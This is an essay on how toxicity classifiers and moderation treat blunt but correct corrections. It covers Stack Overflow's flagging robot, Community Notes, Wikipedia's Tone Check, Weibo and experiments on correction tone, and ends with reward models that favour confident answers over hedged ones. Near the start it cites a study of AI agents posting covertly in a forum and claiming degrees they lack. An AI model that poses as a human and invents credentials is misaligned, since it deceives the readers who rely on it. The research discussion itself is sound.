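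Verifying credentials is a more serious obstacle. Anyone can type "I am an infectious-disease physician", and if that sentence lowered a comment's toxicity score, abusive users would soon learn to add it. Nearly all the perceived experts on Twitter stated their expertise in their profile description, which isn't part of a text-only classifier's input. Harris and colleagues warn that profiles can be deceptive too. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) uses Bender's categories, including credentials, to analyze comments that AI agents posted covertly in an online forum. These agents have no education or career, so any degree they claim to have is false.

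Judging expertise from the writing is also unreliable. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes how language models can present a false health claim in fluent clinical terms with fabricated references, so that readers trust the language instead of checking the content.

Ignoring credentials altogether would discard useful information. The vaccine accounts show that a credential changes the odds that a claim is true, and the exam questions show that a model with limited knowledge can gain a great deal from a reliable physician. But a toxicity score doesn't measure whether a claim is true, and "You idiot" is as insulting from a physician as from anyone else. A credential is also less useful when the software or a moderator can check the claim directly, as with antibiotics and influenza, than when the question is obscure.

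A site could leave credentials out of the score and still use them to decide what happens to a flagged correction. If its author claims relevant expertise, the site could send the correction to a human moderator instead of rejecting it automatically. A false claim would then lead only to a review, and the moderator could check the correction itself. Platforms that verify professionals could give the credential more weight, but only on the subject it covers, since a cardiologist's license is weak evidence of expertise in vaccines and no evidence of expertise in tax law.

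## What happened where such classifiers were deployed

Stack Overflow, the question site for programmers, has used a classifier to find comments that are condescending or dismissive but not abusive. Its users spend much of their time correcting each other's questions and code, so the site is a good test of how such a classifier treats confident correction.

The project grew out of Stack Overflow's (2018) public admission that too many people, especially newer programmers, women and people of color, found the site hostile or elitist. The company promised to start deleting unkind comments and wrote, "We need to stop justifying condescension with the pursuit of quality".

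### What people on the site called unfriendly

Stack Overflow first asked its own staff to sort comments into fine, unwelcoming and abusive. In its *Welcome Wagon*, 57 employees rated 3,992 comments, and by majority vote 7.4% were unwelcoming and 0.3% abusive. The employees saw the whole comment thread but not the question or answer it belonged to, so they often couldn't have known whether a correction was right. Agreement between them (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.39, about the same as for condescension in the Globe and Mail comments. Four employees found nothing unwelcoming, and three objected to more than one in five comments.

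The company then extended the exercise to moderators, registered users, and people who had offered to help make the site more welcoming. Employees called the most comments unwelcoming, followed by moderators, registered users, and the volunteers. The median employee objected to 6.5% of comments and the median person in the other groups to 3.5%. Stack Overflow suggests that people more invested in the site are more sensitive to bad behavior there. Users with a high reputation, which the site awards for useful contributions, objected about as often as users with a low one, so the experienced contributors who took part weren't unusually tolerant of harsh comments.

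The company published examples assembled from real comments to show what raters objected to. One opens with "Why do you want to do this?" and goes on, "You have conflated at least three problems here." If the question does mix several problems, the asker needs to know, because nobody can answer it properly until they are separated. The comment's tone comes from the opening demand for a justification and from "you have conflated", which blames the asker for the confusion. The comment is also a poor correction, since it doesn't name the problems. A reply that listed them would be more useful and probably less irritating.

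Another example begins "The code you posted cannot yield this result", a confident correction with little in it to soften. The commenter then asks for "the real code if you hope to get any help", which more likely caused the offence. Raters labeled the comment as a whole, so a classifier trained on such labels can't identify which sentence was at fault.

### Training on past flags

The classifier learned from a different set of labels. In *The Unfriendly Robot*, Punyon and Montrose describe adapting a language model to the site's comments and training it on two groups of equal size. The "unfriendly" group contained every comment users had ever flagged as offensive, and the other was a random selection of comments.

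A user's flag put a comment in the unfriendly group even if a moderator had rejected the flag. Users had flagged 0.137% of comments as offensive, and moderators had accepted flags on 0.105%, which means they had rejected the flags on nearly a quarter of the flagged comments. If an asker resented a correct remark and flagged it, the remark became an example of unfriendliness. Some of the comments flagged as offensive just said "Thank you". The random group had the opposite problem, because it included unfriendly comments that nobody had flagged. Punyon and Montrose noticed both kinds of error when they read the model's predictions.

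The model correctly classified 85% of the comments in a test set where half were unfriendly. Unfriendly comments are a small minority on the live site, so the same threshold would have produced far too many false positives there. The company therefore had its community team review flags for a few weeks and used the results to adjust the threshold.

The Unfriendly Robot, as the company called it, could only flag comments for review. A human moderator accepted the flag, which removed the comment, or declined it. Punyon and Montrose stress that they had no interest in letting the machine make the final decision. The table shows what moderators did with the robot's flags in 2019 and afterwards, next to the flags users raised in the same periods.

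| | Flags | Accepted | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, version 1 | 15,564 | 6,833 (43.9%) | 8,731 |
| Users, same period | 4,870 | 2,942 (60.4%) | 1,928 |
| Robot, version 2 | 35,341 | 25,695 (72.7%) | 9,646 |
| Users, same period | 11,810 | 7,523 (63.7%) | 4,287 |

Version 1 ran for about nine weeks, and moderators accepted fewer than half of its flags. Deleting every comment it flagged would have removed about 136 comments a day whose flags moderators didn't accept. Version 2 flagged a slightly smaller share of comments (0.83%, down from 0.91%), and moderators accepted its flags more often than they accepted users' flags.

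With version 2 in place, the site removed 0.78% of comments as unfriendly, more than seven times the historical rate. Some of the increase came from users' flags rather than the robot. In 2018 the site had replaced its single "offensive" flag with separate flags for abuse and unfriendliness, and accepted user flags rose from 0.105% of comments to about 0.18%.

The robot's later record is much worse. *How to fix Stack Overflow* (2024), by one of the site's 27 elected moderators, estimates that about 95% of the robot's flags that reached moderators were wrong, and attributes this to changes in how people comment. At that rate, bad flags outnumber good ones by 19 to 1, whereas under version 2 good flags had outnumbered bad ones by 2.7 to 1. This is one person's estimate, and it may leave out rude comments that disappeared before a moderator saw them, but it would have to be very inaccurate for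 the robot still to be working well.

The bad flags that the moderator reprints were on comments such as "best answer ever" and "you deserve a hug !", and none were corrections. The robot may have flagged them because the site treats thanks and pleasantries as clutter and deletes them. Punyon and Montrose acknowledge that moderators accepted some of the robot's flags because the comment deserved removal for another reason. If the company used those decisions as training labels, the robot would have learned to classify gratitude as unfriendly.

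### Newcomers and experienced users

Punyon and Montrose think that most people who write unfriendly comments are earnestly trying to help. They still don't want moderators to argue about intent, because the problem is "the tone the reader experiences". The person addressed may read a comment once or twice, but dozens or hundreds of others will read it later, and some of them may decide not to contribute. Because Punyon and Montrose don't see the commenters as malicious, they propose removing the comment without suspending its author.

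Part of this seems right, since even a well-meant sneer can put someone off. But the experience of "the reader" is an unreliable standard when readers disagree as much as the raters did. It also leaves out what readers learn from the comment. Many of those later readers have the same problem as the asker, and a correction that saves them an afternoon may help them more than its tone bothers them.

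The newcomers' case rests mostly on surveys. When the company asked what people found most frustrating or unappealing about the site, about 10% of respondents cited unfriendliness, the most common kind of answer. *Welcome Wagon* estimates that a programmer who visits once or twice a week will see between one and three unwelcoming comments a month. A few may leave each time, and the site loses their future contributions. An expert can usually make the same correction without the jab.

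In *What a very bad day at work taught me*, Chipps, Stack Overflow's director of public Q&A, writes that experienced users ask where exactly people are being unfriendly, and feel accused when they are trying to help. Chipps gained some sympathy for both sides after introducing an unpopular policy at work. The engineers' objections felt like a personal attack, but when Chipps reread the messages two days later, they contained reasonable arguments and no insults. Chipps concludes that having a dozen people point out your errors "feels terrible" however neutrally they do it. *Stack Overflow Culture* (2018) similarly describes a user who politely closes a duplicate question, and an asker who then concludes that the site is full of "traffic cop" moderators.

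If Chipps is right, a classifier that scores one comment at a time will miss much of what hurts newcomers. Twelve plain corrections could each get a good score, and deleting the bluntest would help only a little because the asker would still face the other eleven.

Preventing mistakes in questions may work better than screening the replies. The company tested a form that guides people through writing a question, and used the robot to measure the effect. The form was associated with 5% fewer comments overall and 20% fewer unfriendly ones. Presumably fewer questions needed correcting, and the reduction didn't require moderators to delete anything.

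Experts also leave Stack Overflow for reasons unrelated to tone. *Bye Stack Overflow* (2026) describes its author's decision to quit after more than 15 years because other users had closed and deleted a question that a software maintainer was willing and able to answer. A rule about questions, which no civility classifier enforces, kept the maintainer from answering.

### What an accepted flag leaves open

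A moderator who accepts a flag agrees that the comment should be removed, not that it did harm. A reply in *Why were two unfriendly or unkind flags on obviously unfriendly comments declined*, on a sister site for travelers, explains that a moderator who thinks "rude" is too strong can decline the flag and delete the comment anyway. It adds that a comment can be both rude and true, and that a moderator may agree with a comment and still remove it. Accepted flags therefore can't be counted as harmful comments, or declined flags as comments that stayed up.

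A moderator also can't accept a flag on only part of a comment. *Norm violation in online communities* (Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield, 2020) reprints several comments that Stack Overflow's moderators deleted. One advised someone to convert a value "into seconds, then compare" and added, "I think you learned that in your school." This closely resembles the condescending "as most of us learned at school" in the reply about antibiotics. The advice is ordinary technical help, so the tone seems to have prompted the deletion, which removed the advice as well. Whether this left anyone worse off depends on whether the same advice appeared elsewhere on the page, which the study doesn't report.

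The loss is somewhat limited because the robot checked only comments and never flagged answers, where users post full solutions. But someone who spots an error in another person's answer may well point it out in a comment.

We can't tell from deletion counts how many such corrections the site lost. Cheriyan and colleagues followed comments posted on 2 December 2019 under questions about two programming languages, and found that 3,221 had disappeared by mid-February. They classed 16% of these as thanks, apologies and welcomes, and the other 84% as "no longer needed", a category for which they say the specific reason is unknown. They noticed only nine cases of personal harassment.

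Those nine can't be all the comments removed for their tone. About 14% of the day's comments vanished within two months. Punyon and Montrose report that the site was removing 0.78% of comments as unfriendly in that period. If so, about one deletion in 18, or 180 of the 3,221, should have been for unfriendliness. Most of those 180 were presumably either filed under "no longer needed" or deleted before the researchers could save them. Any blunt but correct remarks would have disappeared from view in the same way.

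A proper audit would need the text of each flagged comment, the post it responded to, who or what raised the flag, and the moderator's reason. Programmers who know the subject could then take a random sample and judge whether each comment corrected a real mistake and whether readers could still find the correction on the page. They would also have to check whether the author had reposted it in milder words. The sample needn't be large. If 10% of 400 accepted flags had removed a useful correction, the true share would probably be within three percentage points of that.

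Stack Overflow evidently kept the text of flagged comments, since it trained the robot on them. ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, also keeps some of the other records. According to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), its moderators can still see the comments they remove, and they usually reply to the author to explain how to appeal.

Finding out whether the comments did harm would take a separate study. It could compare how likely newcomers were to post again after a flagged correction and after a milder correction of the same mistake.

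### Community Notes on X

Stack Overflow's robot screened everyday comments. Other platforms have built special channels for correcting falsehoods, and tone can matter there too. On X, users can propose a Community Note, a short correction with sources. The note appears under a misleading post only if contributors with different points of view rate it helpful.

X has an automated check for notes written by AI systems. Developers can send it a draft before submitting the note, and according to X's *Evaluate Community Notes*, it returns a single number, "claim_opinion_score". The name suggests that the check separates factual claims from opinion, but X's documentation doesn't define the score. *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes an AI writer whose drafts must pass this check and checks on length and links before they go to X. An opinionated phrase might therefore stop a correct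 note, though the developer could reword it and try again. X describes the system as a pilot test.

Human raters also judge tone. A representative of X told Canadian members of parliament that raters consider whether a note uses neutral or unbiased language, cites a good source and addresses the claim (transcript on openparliament.ca). Neutral language may help a note succeed. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had an AI system write 1,614 notes and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Among politically central raters, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). The reasons raters ticked suggest they found the AI notes more neutrally worded and better sourced. The study doesn't separate these two advantages, so it can't show how much tone contributed.

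Although the AI notes received better ratings, only 13% of them were shown to the public, compared with 18% of the human notes. Timing may explain part of the gap. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, and the scoring formula penalizes notes with fewer ratings.

Political disagreement can block a correction altogether. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a false claim about a candidate's vote count, which came from a lag in a news agency's data feed. People and AI systems submitted more than 50 notes pointing this out, and none won broad enough agreement to appear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, argue that this weakness is built into the system,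 because it selects notes with support across party lines. The obstacle in these cases is the topic, so a more tactful note would probably have failed too.

### Tone Check on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's Tone Check applies to article text, not to discussions between editors. A small language model checks new text for "promotional, derogatory, or otherwise subjective language", according to Wikipedia's *Edit check/Tone Check* page, and the software displays a prompt suggesting that the editor consider revising it. The editor can still publish the text unchanged. Someone who corrected an article by adding that a theory is "laughably wrong" might see the prompt, but could use the same words on a discussion page without triggering it.

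Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* describes an experiment on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias that began in September 2025. It compares newer editors who see the Tone Check prompt with others who would have seen it but don't. The measures include how many people abandon their edit and how many reject the prompt as irrelevant. The test plan is more informative than anything Stack Overflow published about its robot, because it covers the contributions that might be lost. Rejections also give the developers an estimate of false positives from the people affected, though an editor who is fond of a biased sentence may also call the prompt irrelevant.

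Under the plan, the developers would stop expanding the feature if it reduced the share of edits that people finished by 20% or more. This limit is generous, and the developers couldn't tell from the completion rate alone whether the lost edits included corrections from experts who took offense at the prompt.

Wikimedia Phabricator now lists the feature as on by default at partner Wikipedias, but it has not yet been released to all Wikipedias. A related tool uses the same model to find biased passages in existing articles and suggests that newcomers fix them, without blocking anyone. In a 2026 test on four Wikipedias, newcomers completed this task 38.7% more often than the usual copyediting task, with no drop in quality, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

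### Paid corrections on Weibo

Weibo pays users 5 to 50 yuan for an approved annotation, its version of a Community Note. According to its announcement, translated in *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*, the platform reviews annotations for factual accuracy, relevance and compliance with its community rules. Tone isn't a separate criterion, though the community rules may well cover it.

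Contributors often can't tell why an annotation failed. In interviews, they suggested weak evidence, wording, duplication, timing and the sensitivity of the topic, and one compared submitting an annotation to "buying a lottery ticket". Of the 42,853 annotations in the study, 7.9% were visible on the original post when the researchers checked. This isn't an approval rate, because over a third of the original posts were inaccessible and some annotations may have appeared earlier and since disappeared. It also doesn't show whether brusque annotations did worse than polite ones.

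Hostile tone on Weibo most clearly harms the people making corrections. By the researchers' automated labels, an average of 9% of the comments responding to annotations with little engagement were toxic, compared with 63% for those with the most engagement. One contributor reported being cursed at in thousands of comments after people had first asked politely for the annotation to be taken down. A toxicity classifier that filtered those comments would protect someone who corrects falsehoods, provided it did not also filter the annotation.

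## Whether the tone of a correction changes its effect on people

When a site removes a blunt correction, readers lose the chance to learn from it. That loss may be small if an insult makes people disregard the facts beside it. Researchers have tested whether tone changes a correction's effect on onlookers and on the people being corrected, and one experiment followed what corrected people shared afterwards. These outcomes need to be considered separately, because a reply can convince onlookers and still anger the person it corrects.

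### What onlookers believe

In *Do the right thing*, Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020) recruited 610 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them a simulated Twitter feed. One post was a meme claiming that pasteurization "kills the nutrients in raw milk". Some participants, chosen at random, saw only the meme. The rest also saw two replies from other users, with links to American health agencies. Both users wrote that pasteurization doesn't affect the nutrients, and the second added that it prevents illness from bacteria.

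The neutral replies gave only these facts. The affirming ones added sympathy, such as "I know it can be super confusing". The uncivil ones added "Oh come on, don't be stupid" and a reference to "idiots like you". Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales, where higher numbers meant more false belief or more incivility.

| Replies shown | False belief about nutrition | False belief about safety | Incivility of the replies | Incivility of the meme post |
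|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.22 | 3.02 | n/a | 3.05 |
| Neutral | 3.11 | 2.74 | 2.81 | 3.23 |
| Affirming | 3.31 | 2.78 | 2.57 | 3.21 |
| Uncivil | 3.15 | 2.74 | 4.08 | 3.55 |

The uncivil replies lowered false belief about nutrition by 1.07 points and the neutral ones by 1.11. Both effects are about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for two short replies. The differences between the three tones were not statistically significant (p = 0.49), but rudeness could still have made the replies modestly less effective. The published standard errors imply a margin of error of about 0.34 points for the difference between uncivil and neutral replies, so the uncivil ones may have been up to 0.38 points less effective, which would still leave them with about two thirds of the neutral replies' effect.

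The uncivil version also contained the phrase "Everyone knows", which works much like "as most of us learned at school" in the condescending reply about antibiotics. The experiment therefore tested condescension and insult together and can't separate their effects.

People who saw the uncivil replies did rate the original post as less civil, although its wording was the same for everyone. Bode and colleagues didn't test whether the replies put anyone off the discussion. They caution that tone may matter more on emotional or partisan subjects than on raw milk. Participants also rated the uncivil replies as only moderately uncivil.

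Other research on the wording of corrections is mixed. *A Survey on the Role of Crowds in Combating Online Misinformation* (2023) describes one study in which ridicule reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but empathetic counterarguments had no significant effect. In another, people found a formal correction more believable than a conversational one. Neither result suggests that a correction needs a warm tone to be effective.

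### What the person corrected believes

Onlookers have little pride at stake, but the person who shared the falsehood has more and might be expected to react badly to a flat contradiction. Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), in *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, tested this with 2,228 Americans who read up to 28 real headlines, half of them false, and said which they would share. The 1,589 people who chose a false headline immediately saw a comment from a fictional user correcting them.

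The direct comment began "No way do I believe this article—it's definitely not true." The hedged one began "I'm not sure about this article—it might not be true." Both then cited the fact-checking site Snopes, either briefly or with slightly more explanation.

People rated the hedged comment about 0.6 points less aggressive and 0.4 points more polite on seven-point scales, and they thought slightly better of the person who wrote it. The 0.6 and 0.4 figures are twice the published regression coefficients, which appear, from their standard errors, to equal half the gap between the groups.

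Hedging had no clear effect on belief. When participants rated how accurate the story now seemed, the two groups differed by about 0.04 points on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of roughly 0.1. Participants also wrote replies to the comment, and other people rated how far each reply accepted the correction. Replies to the hedged comment scored about 0.12 points higher on a seven-point scale, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), so hedging may help a little. Martel and colleagues tested only one hedged wording, and they warn against reading their results as proof that style makes no difference.

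The experiment had no uncorrected group, so it can't show how well either comment worked. On average, participants said the story seemed somewhat less accurate than before, but some may have said so to please the researchers. They also only imagined sharing the headline, which is less embarrassing than making a mistake in public.

Tentative wording may have more effect in longer texts. *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information* cites an experiment by Mayweg-Paus and Jucks in which readers accepted an online health article more readily when it used phrases like "is presumably similar" instead of "is similar". Such hedges are also more accurate when the evidence is incomplete. On a settled question, such as whether antibiotics work against influenza, hedging would make the correction less accurate, and any gain was too small for Martel and colleagues to detect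 reliably.

### Chatbots that skip the pleasantries

Chatbots allow a stricter test, because researchers can change a chatbot's instructions and measure the effect on its persuasiveness. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4, which argued against the theory, and rated their confidence again. The first experiment included 1,290 believers.

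The standard chatbot was friendly as well as informative. One variant was told to give accurate information about the evidence, without being told to persuade. Another had to persuade as briefly as possible. A third had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, though it still said that the theory was false. A language model then rated the chatbot's opening messages for factual rebuttal and for rapport, such as validating the participant and finding common ground. The table shows how far each variant's ratings were from the standard version's, in standard deviations.

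| Version of the chatbot | Factual rebuttal | Rapport | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 0 | 10.9 |
| Inform only | −0.17 | −1.42 | 11.6 |
| Brief | −0.35 | −1.12 | 13.8 |
| No facts | −1.90 | −0.03 | 3.8 |

Two versions lacked most of the standard version's rapport but were about as persuasive. The version without facts had all of that rapport but was only about a third as persuasive. Rand had described the same pattern to Nieman Lab, saying "I think the politeness isn't key."

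The experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of about 6 or 7 points. The version that only informed could plausibly be anywhere from 3.7 points less persuasive than the standard chatbot to 4.9 points more persuasive. Friendliness could therefore account for anywhere between none and a third of the effect.

None of these chatbots was rude, even in a further version where participants were told that they would be debating the AI. The chatbot's instructions were the same as in the standard version, and the introduction still called the AI "neutral and non-judgmental". Belief fell by 11.9 points in that version. These results support the plain reply about antibiotics, which leaves out the pleasantries. They don't show how believers would have reacted to "Oh dear" or "you idiot".

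Comment sections also rarely allow three rounds of conversation. In a second experiment, with 903 believers and a newer model, Costello and colleagues compared the full conversation with a single message tailored to the participant's reasons. The message lowered belief by 11.8 points, the conversation by 14.6, and an unrelated chat by 1.4. One well-informed reply can apparently have most of the effect of a conversation.

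People might tolerate a brisk manner from a machine but resent it from a person. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested part of this on 955 people and found that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The experiment varied who participants thought they were talking to, but it did not show whether a curt human would do as well as a curt chatbot.

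### What corrected people share next

People can accept a correction and still behave worse afterward. In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) identified 2,000 Twitter users who had shared one of 11 false political stories, then replied to them from automated accounts that looked like ordinary people. According to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, a typical reply said "I'm uncertain about this article — it might not be true" and linked to Snopes.

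Over the next 24 hours, the quality of the news sources these users retweeted fell by about 1%. Their retweets also became slightly more partisan, and the language in them became about 3% more toxic. The tweets they wrote themselves didn't change significantly. People put little thought into retweets, so Rand suggests that a public correction draws their attention away from accuracy and towards social concerns such as embarrassment. The effects were slightly larger when the correction came from an account with the same politics, so hostility between parties is an unlikely cause.

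All the replies were polite and hedged, so the experiment can't show whether blunt ones would have done more damage. That seems possible if embarrassment is the cause, since an insult adds to it. But the result means that civil wording doesn't prevent the damage, because the replies already contained the hedging words that a civility classifier would reward.

The changes were also small, and Mosleh and colleagues measured what the corrected users shared, not what their followers learned from the reply. The benefit of a correction to onlookers could easily outweigh the harm from a few worse retweets. Nobody seems to have measured both effects in one experiment.

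### Trust in the person making the correction

*Hot topics in science communication* (König and Jucks, 2019) found that aggressive language made a speaker in a scientific debate seem less trustworthy and his information less credible. Participants watched the debate with the speaker using either neutral or aggressive language. For example, the neutral version referred to "a series of methodological mistakes" and the aggressive version to "a series of really dumb methodological mistakes". Participants who saw the aggressive version also felt they had learned less. Introducing the speaker as a lobbyist instead of a scientist also reduced trust in him but, unlike his tone, didn't affect how credible participants found his information.

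*Keep Calm in Heated Debates*, by Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues, found a similar loss of trust among 222 prospective teachers who read a newspaper article about two experts arguing over a scientific question. Readers of the uncivil version rated both experts lower on expertise, integrity and benevolence, but did not rate the findings as any less useful for the classroom.

These results partly conflict with those on raw milk, where insults barely affected belief. One explanation is that the rude replies about milk linked to official health agencies, so readers didn't have to trust the person who wrote them. The audience of a debate has to rely much more on the speakers. If this is right, rudeness should make experts less persuasive when they rely on "I am an infectious-disease physician" than when they link to a good source. An experiment could test this by adding a link to half of the replies,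 but none of these studies did.

Confidence can also reduce trust when it looks like an unwillingness to learn. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025) gave 317 people an article about a fictional researcher who studied treatments for long COVID. In one version, a colleague described the researcher as "not afraid to assert what she knows". In another, the colleague described her as not afraid to admit when she didn't yet know something. A control version left out such remarks.

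Trust averaged 5.62 for the assertive researcher, 6.17 for the control and 6.43 for the humble researcher. The assertive researcher scored a little over half a standard deviation below the control, while the difference between the humble researcher and the control was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, in which 369 people rated a psychologist, both differences were significant. Describing the scientist as humble or assertive also changed how much people believed the research.

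This result comes closest to showing a penalty for confident experts, but participants only read what colleagues said about the scientist's general attitude and didn't see her correct anyone. Koetke and colleagues define intellectual humility as awareness that one's knowledge may be limited or wrong. Someone who has that awareness and is open to revising their views can still say flatly that antibiotics don't cure influenza, because that question is settled.

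A correction can also affect trust and belief differently. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot made false statements, and then the same chatbot, an expert chatbot or a webpage corrected them. All three reduced false belief about equally, but the original chatbot kept more of its credibility when it corrected itself. The study had about 100 participants, so it could have missed small differences in belief. Even if a single rude reply corrects a false belief, an expert who frequently corrects people still has reason to care about trust, because the next audience may be less willing to listen.

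People writing their own corrections have good reason to keep the tone neutral, because the neutral version of a correction persuaded onlookers at least as well as the rude one and should protect the writer's standing. *How to Communicate Science* (2024), a review of 171 publications, also recommends neutral language, along with citations and expert sources.

### From persuasion to moderation

A moderator has a different choice, because the rude correction already exists. If rude and civil corrections persuade equally well, removing the rude one takes away a reply that was working. But the insult would also be unnecessary, because a civil version would have worked just as well. Which point matters more depends on how often a civil version appears.

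The raw milk experiment allows a rough estimate. Suppose that a site deletes the uncivil replies, and that neutral ones replace them with probability p, in time for the same readers. Compared with leaving the uncivil replies up, average false belief about nutrition rises by:

1.07 − 1.11 × p

If a site removes an uncivil correction and no neutral one replaces it, the site loses the full 1.07 points. To break even, it needs a replacement about 96% of the time. That figure drops to about 66% if uncivil replies are 0.38 points weaker than neutral ones, the largest gap within the margin of error. The loss would be smaller wherever other good corrections stay on the page.

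Experts whose corrections are removed may well not rewrite them. They have already spent time on the first version, usually unpaid, and a removal notice can feel like an accusation. Someone who cares about the subject may try again, while a busy physician may decide that the site isn't worth the trouble. Nobody appears to have measured how often either happens, although that is the most important number in the calculation.

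A defender of removal could argue that if commenters know a site deletes insults, many will leave them out from the start, and the site loses nothing. This is a good argument for a rule against "you idiot", which everyone can recognize and which adds no information. It is much weaker for software that over-flags comments containing "you", as Claude Haiku did in Yue's test, because an expert can't easily learn to avoid a penalty that depends on such wording.

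The calculation also includes only effects on belief. An insult hurts the person it addresses even if every onlooker learns something, and unfriendly comments may drive newcomers away. A site could reasonably accept losing some corrections to prevent these harms. It has much less reason to remove a correction for being direct, since the direct comment in Martel and colleagues' experiment insulted nobody and persuaded about as well as the hedged one.

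Asking people to revise uncivil replies before posting would probably lose fewer corrections than deleting the replies. Suppose the prompt made 20% of people give up, the level at which Wikipedia's developers planned to stop expanding Tone Check, and the rest posted a neutral version. By the same formula, false belief would rise by about 0.18 points, a sixth of the rise from deleting every uncivil reply without replacement. If some people ignored the prompt and posted their original replies, the rise would be smaller, but their insults would stay up.

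## What reward models prefer

Costello and colleagues instructed their chatbots to argue against people's conspiracy theories. Without such instructions, whether and how bluntly a chatbot tells a user "that's false" depends partly on the reward model that scored its answers in training. A chatbot would learn to avoid confident corrections if the reward model gave them low scores. In most tests, confidence raises an answer's score, but disagreeing with the user sometimes lowers it.

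### How a preference for a manner becomes a score

The standard formula for turning the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that people will prefer one of them is called the Bradley-Terry model. It dates from 1952, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). To fit it to the recorded choices, training makes the following quantity, averaged over all pairs of answers, as small as possible. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give it in this form:

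loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows as the rejected answer's score rises above the chosen one's. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself.

Suppose 75% of people choose the plain reply about antibiotics over the hedged one. The loss is smallest when the formula also gives 75%, which requires a gap of ln(75/25), or 1.10 points. Suppose also that 70% choose a correct answer over a wrong one when both sound equally sure. This requires a gap of ln(70/30), or 0.85 points.

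If the reward model adds these effects, a correct but hedged answer scores 0.25 points below a wrong answer stated plainly, and the formula predicts that only 44% of people would prefer the correct one. If only 60% had chosen the plain reply over the hedged one, the penalty for hedging would be 0.41 points, and the formula would predict that 61% prefer the correct answer. A strong enough preference for a confident manner can therefore lead the reward model to score a wrong answer above a correct one.

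### Plain, emphatic and hedged answers

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested a small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They used it to score responses to questions about countries' capitals, with the responses starting with one of 30 openings that chatbots often produce. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw openings of the same kinds and said whether they would rely on the answer or look it up.

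| Opening | Example | Average reward | People who would rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It's…" | 4.03 | 86.3% |
| Emphatic | "I'm sure it's…" | 0.82 | 89.4% |
| Hedged | "I'm not sure, maybe it's…" | −1.86 | 9.5% |

Hedged openings scored lowest by a wide margin. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these averages imply that people would prefer a plain answer to a hedged one 99.7% of the time. Emphasis also lowered the score, and the same formula implies that people would prefer a plain answer to an emphatic one 96% of the time. People in the experiment trusted plain and emphatic openings about equally, so a lack of trust doesn't explain the lower score for emphasis.

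The test was rather artificial. Zhou and colleagues describe the response as an opening such as "I think it's", without making clear whether the name of a capital followed. Many of the hedges they collected express near-total ignorance, such as "I'm confused, maybe it's". Reward models may penalize a milder hedge less, since 64% of people would rely on "I believe it's", compared with 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

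Zhou and colleagues then looked at four sets of human choices that OpenAssistant had used to train the model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). Zhou and colleagues conclude that the raters were biased against uncertainty but not toward certainty.

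The human preference for plain answers over hedged ones is far too small to explain the reward model's scores directly. A preference of about 54.5% to 45.5% would correspond to a gap of 0.18 points, but the reward model's gap was 5.9 points. One likely reason is that a hedge is a single phrase in a long answer in the training data, but it made up most of the text in the test. Hedging and emphasis would probably both affect the score less in an answer of ordinary length.

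Leng and colleagues tested how reward models respond when a chatbot states its confidence as a number. They took pairs of identical answers and gave one a confidence rating of 7 to 10 and the other a rating of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favored the answer with the higher rating, even when both were copies of an answer that people had rejected in favor of a different one. This fits the result on capitals, where emphatic openings also beat hedged ones. Every answer in these comparisons had a rating, so they don't show that a high rating beats no rating.

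As a remedy, Leng and colleagues trained a reward model further on answers with confidence ratings, to make high confidence raise the scores of chosen answers and lower those of rejected ones. The model then scored rejected answers higher when their confidence ratings were low.

### Hedging in newer reward models

Reward models newer than the one Zhou and colleagues tested still penalize hedges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) retested that model along with four newer ones, including the top model in a public ranking of reward models. They used questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning from four datasets. Each answer had a direct version, "The answer is…", and a hedged one, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…".

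Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The table shows each model's drop and how often it scored the hedged correct answer above a wrong answer stated directly, averaged over the four datasets. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall after correction | Hedged correct answer wins | Wins after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
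| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 40% | 49% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 28% | 60% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 53% | 74% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 52% | 75% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 46% | 72% |

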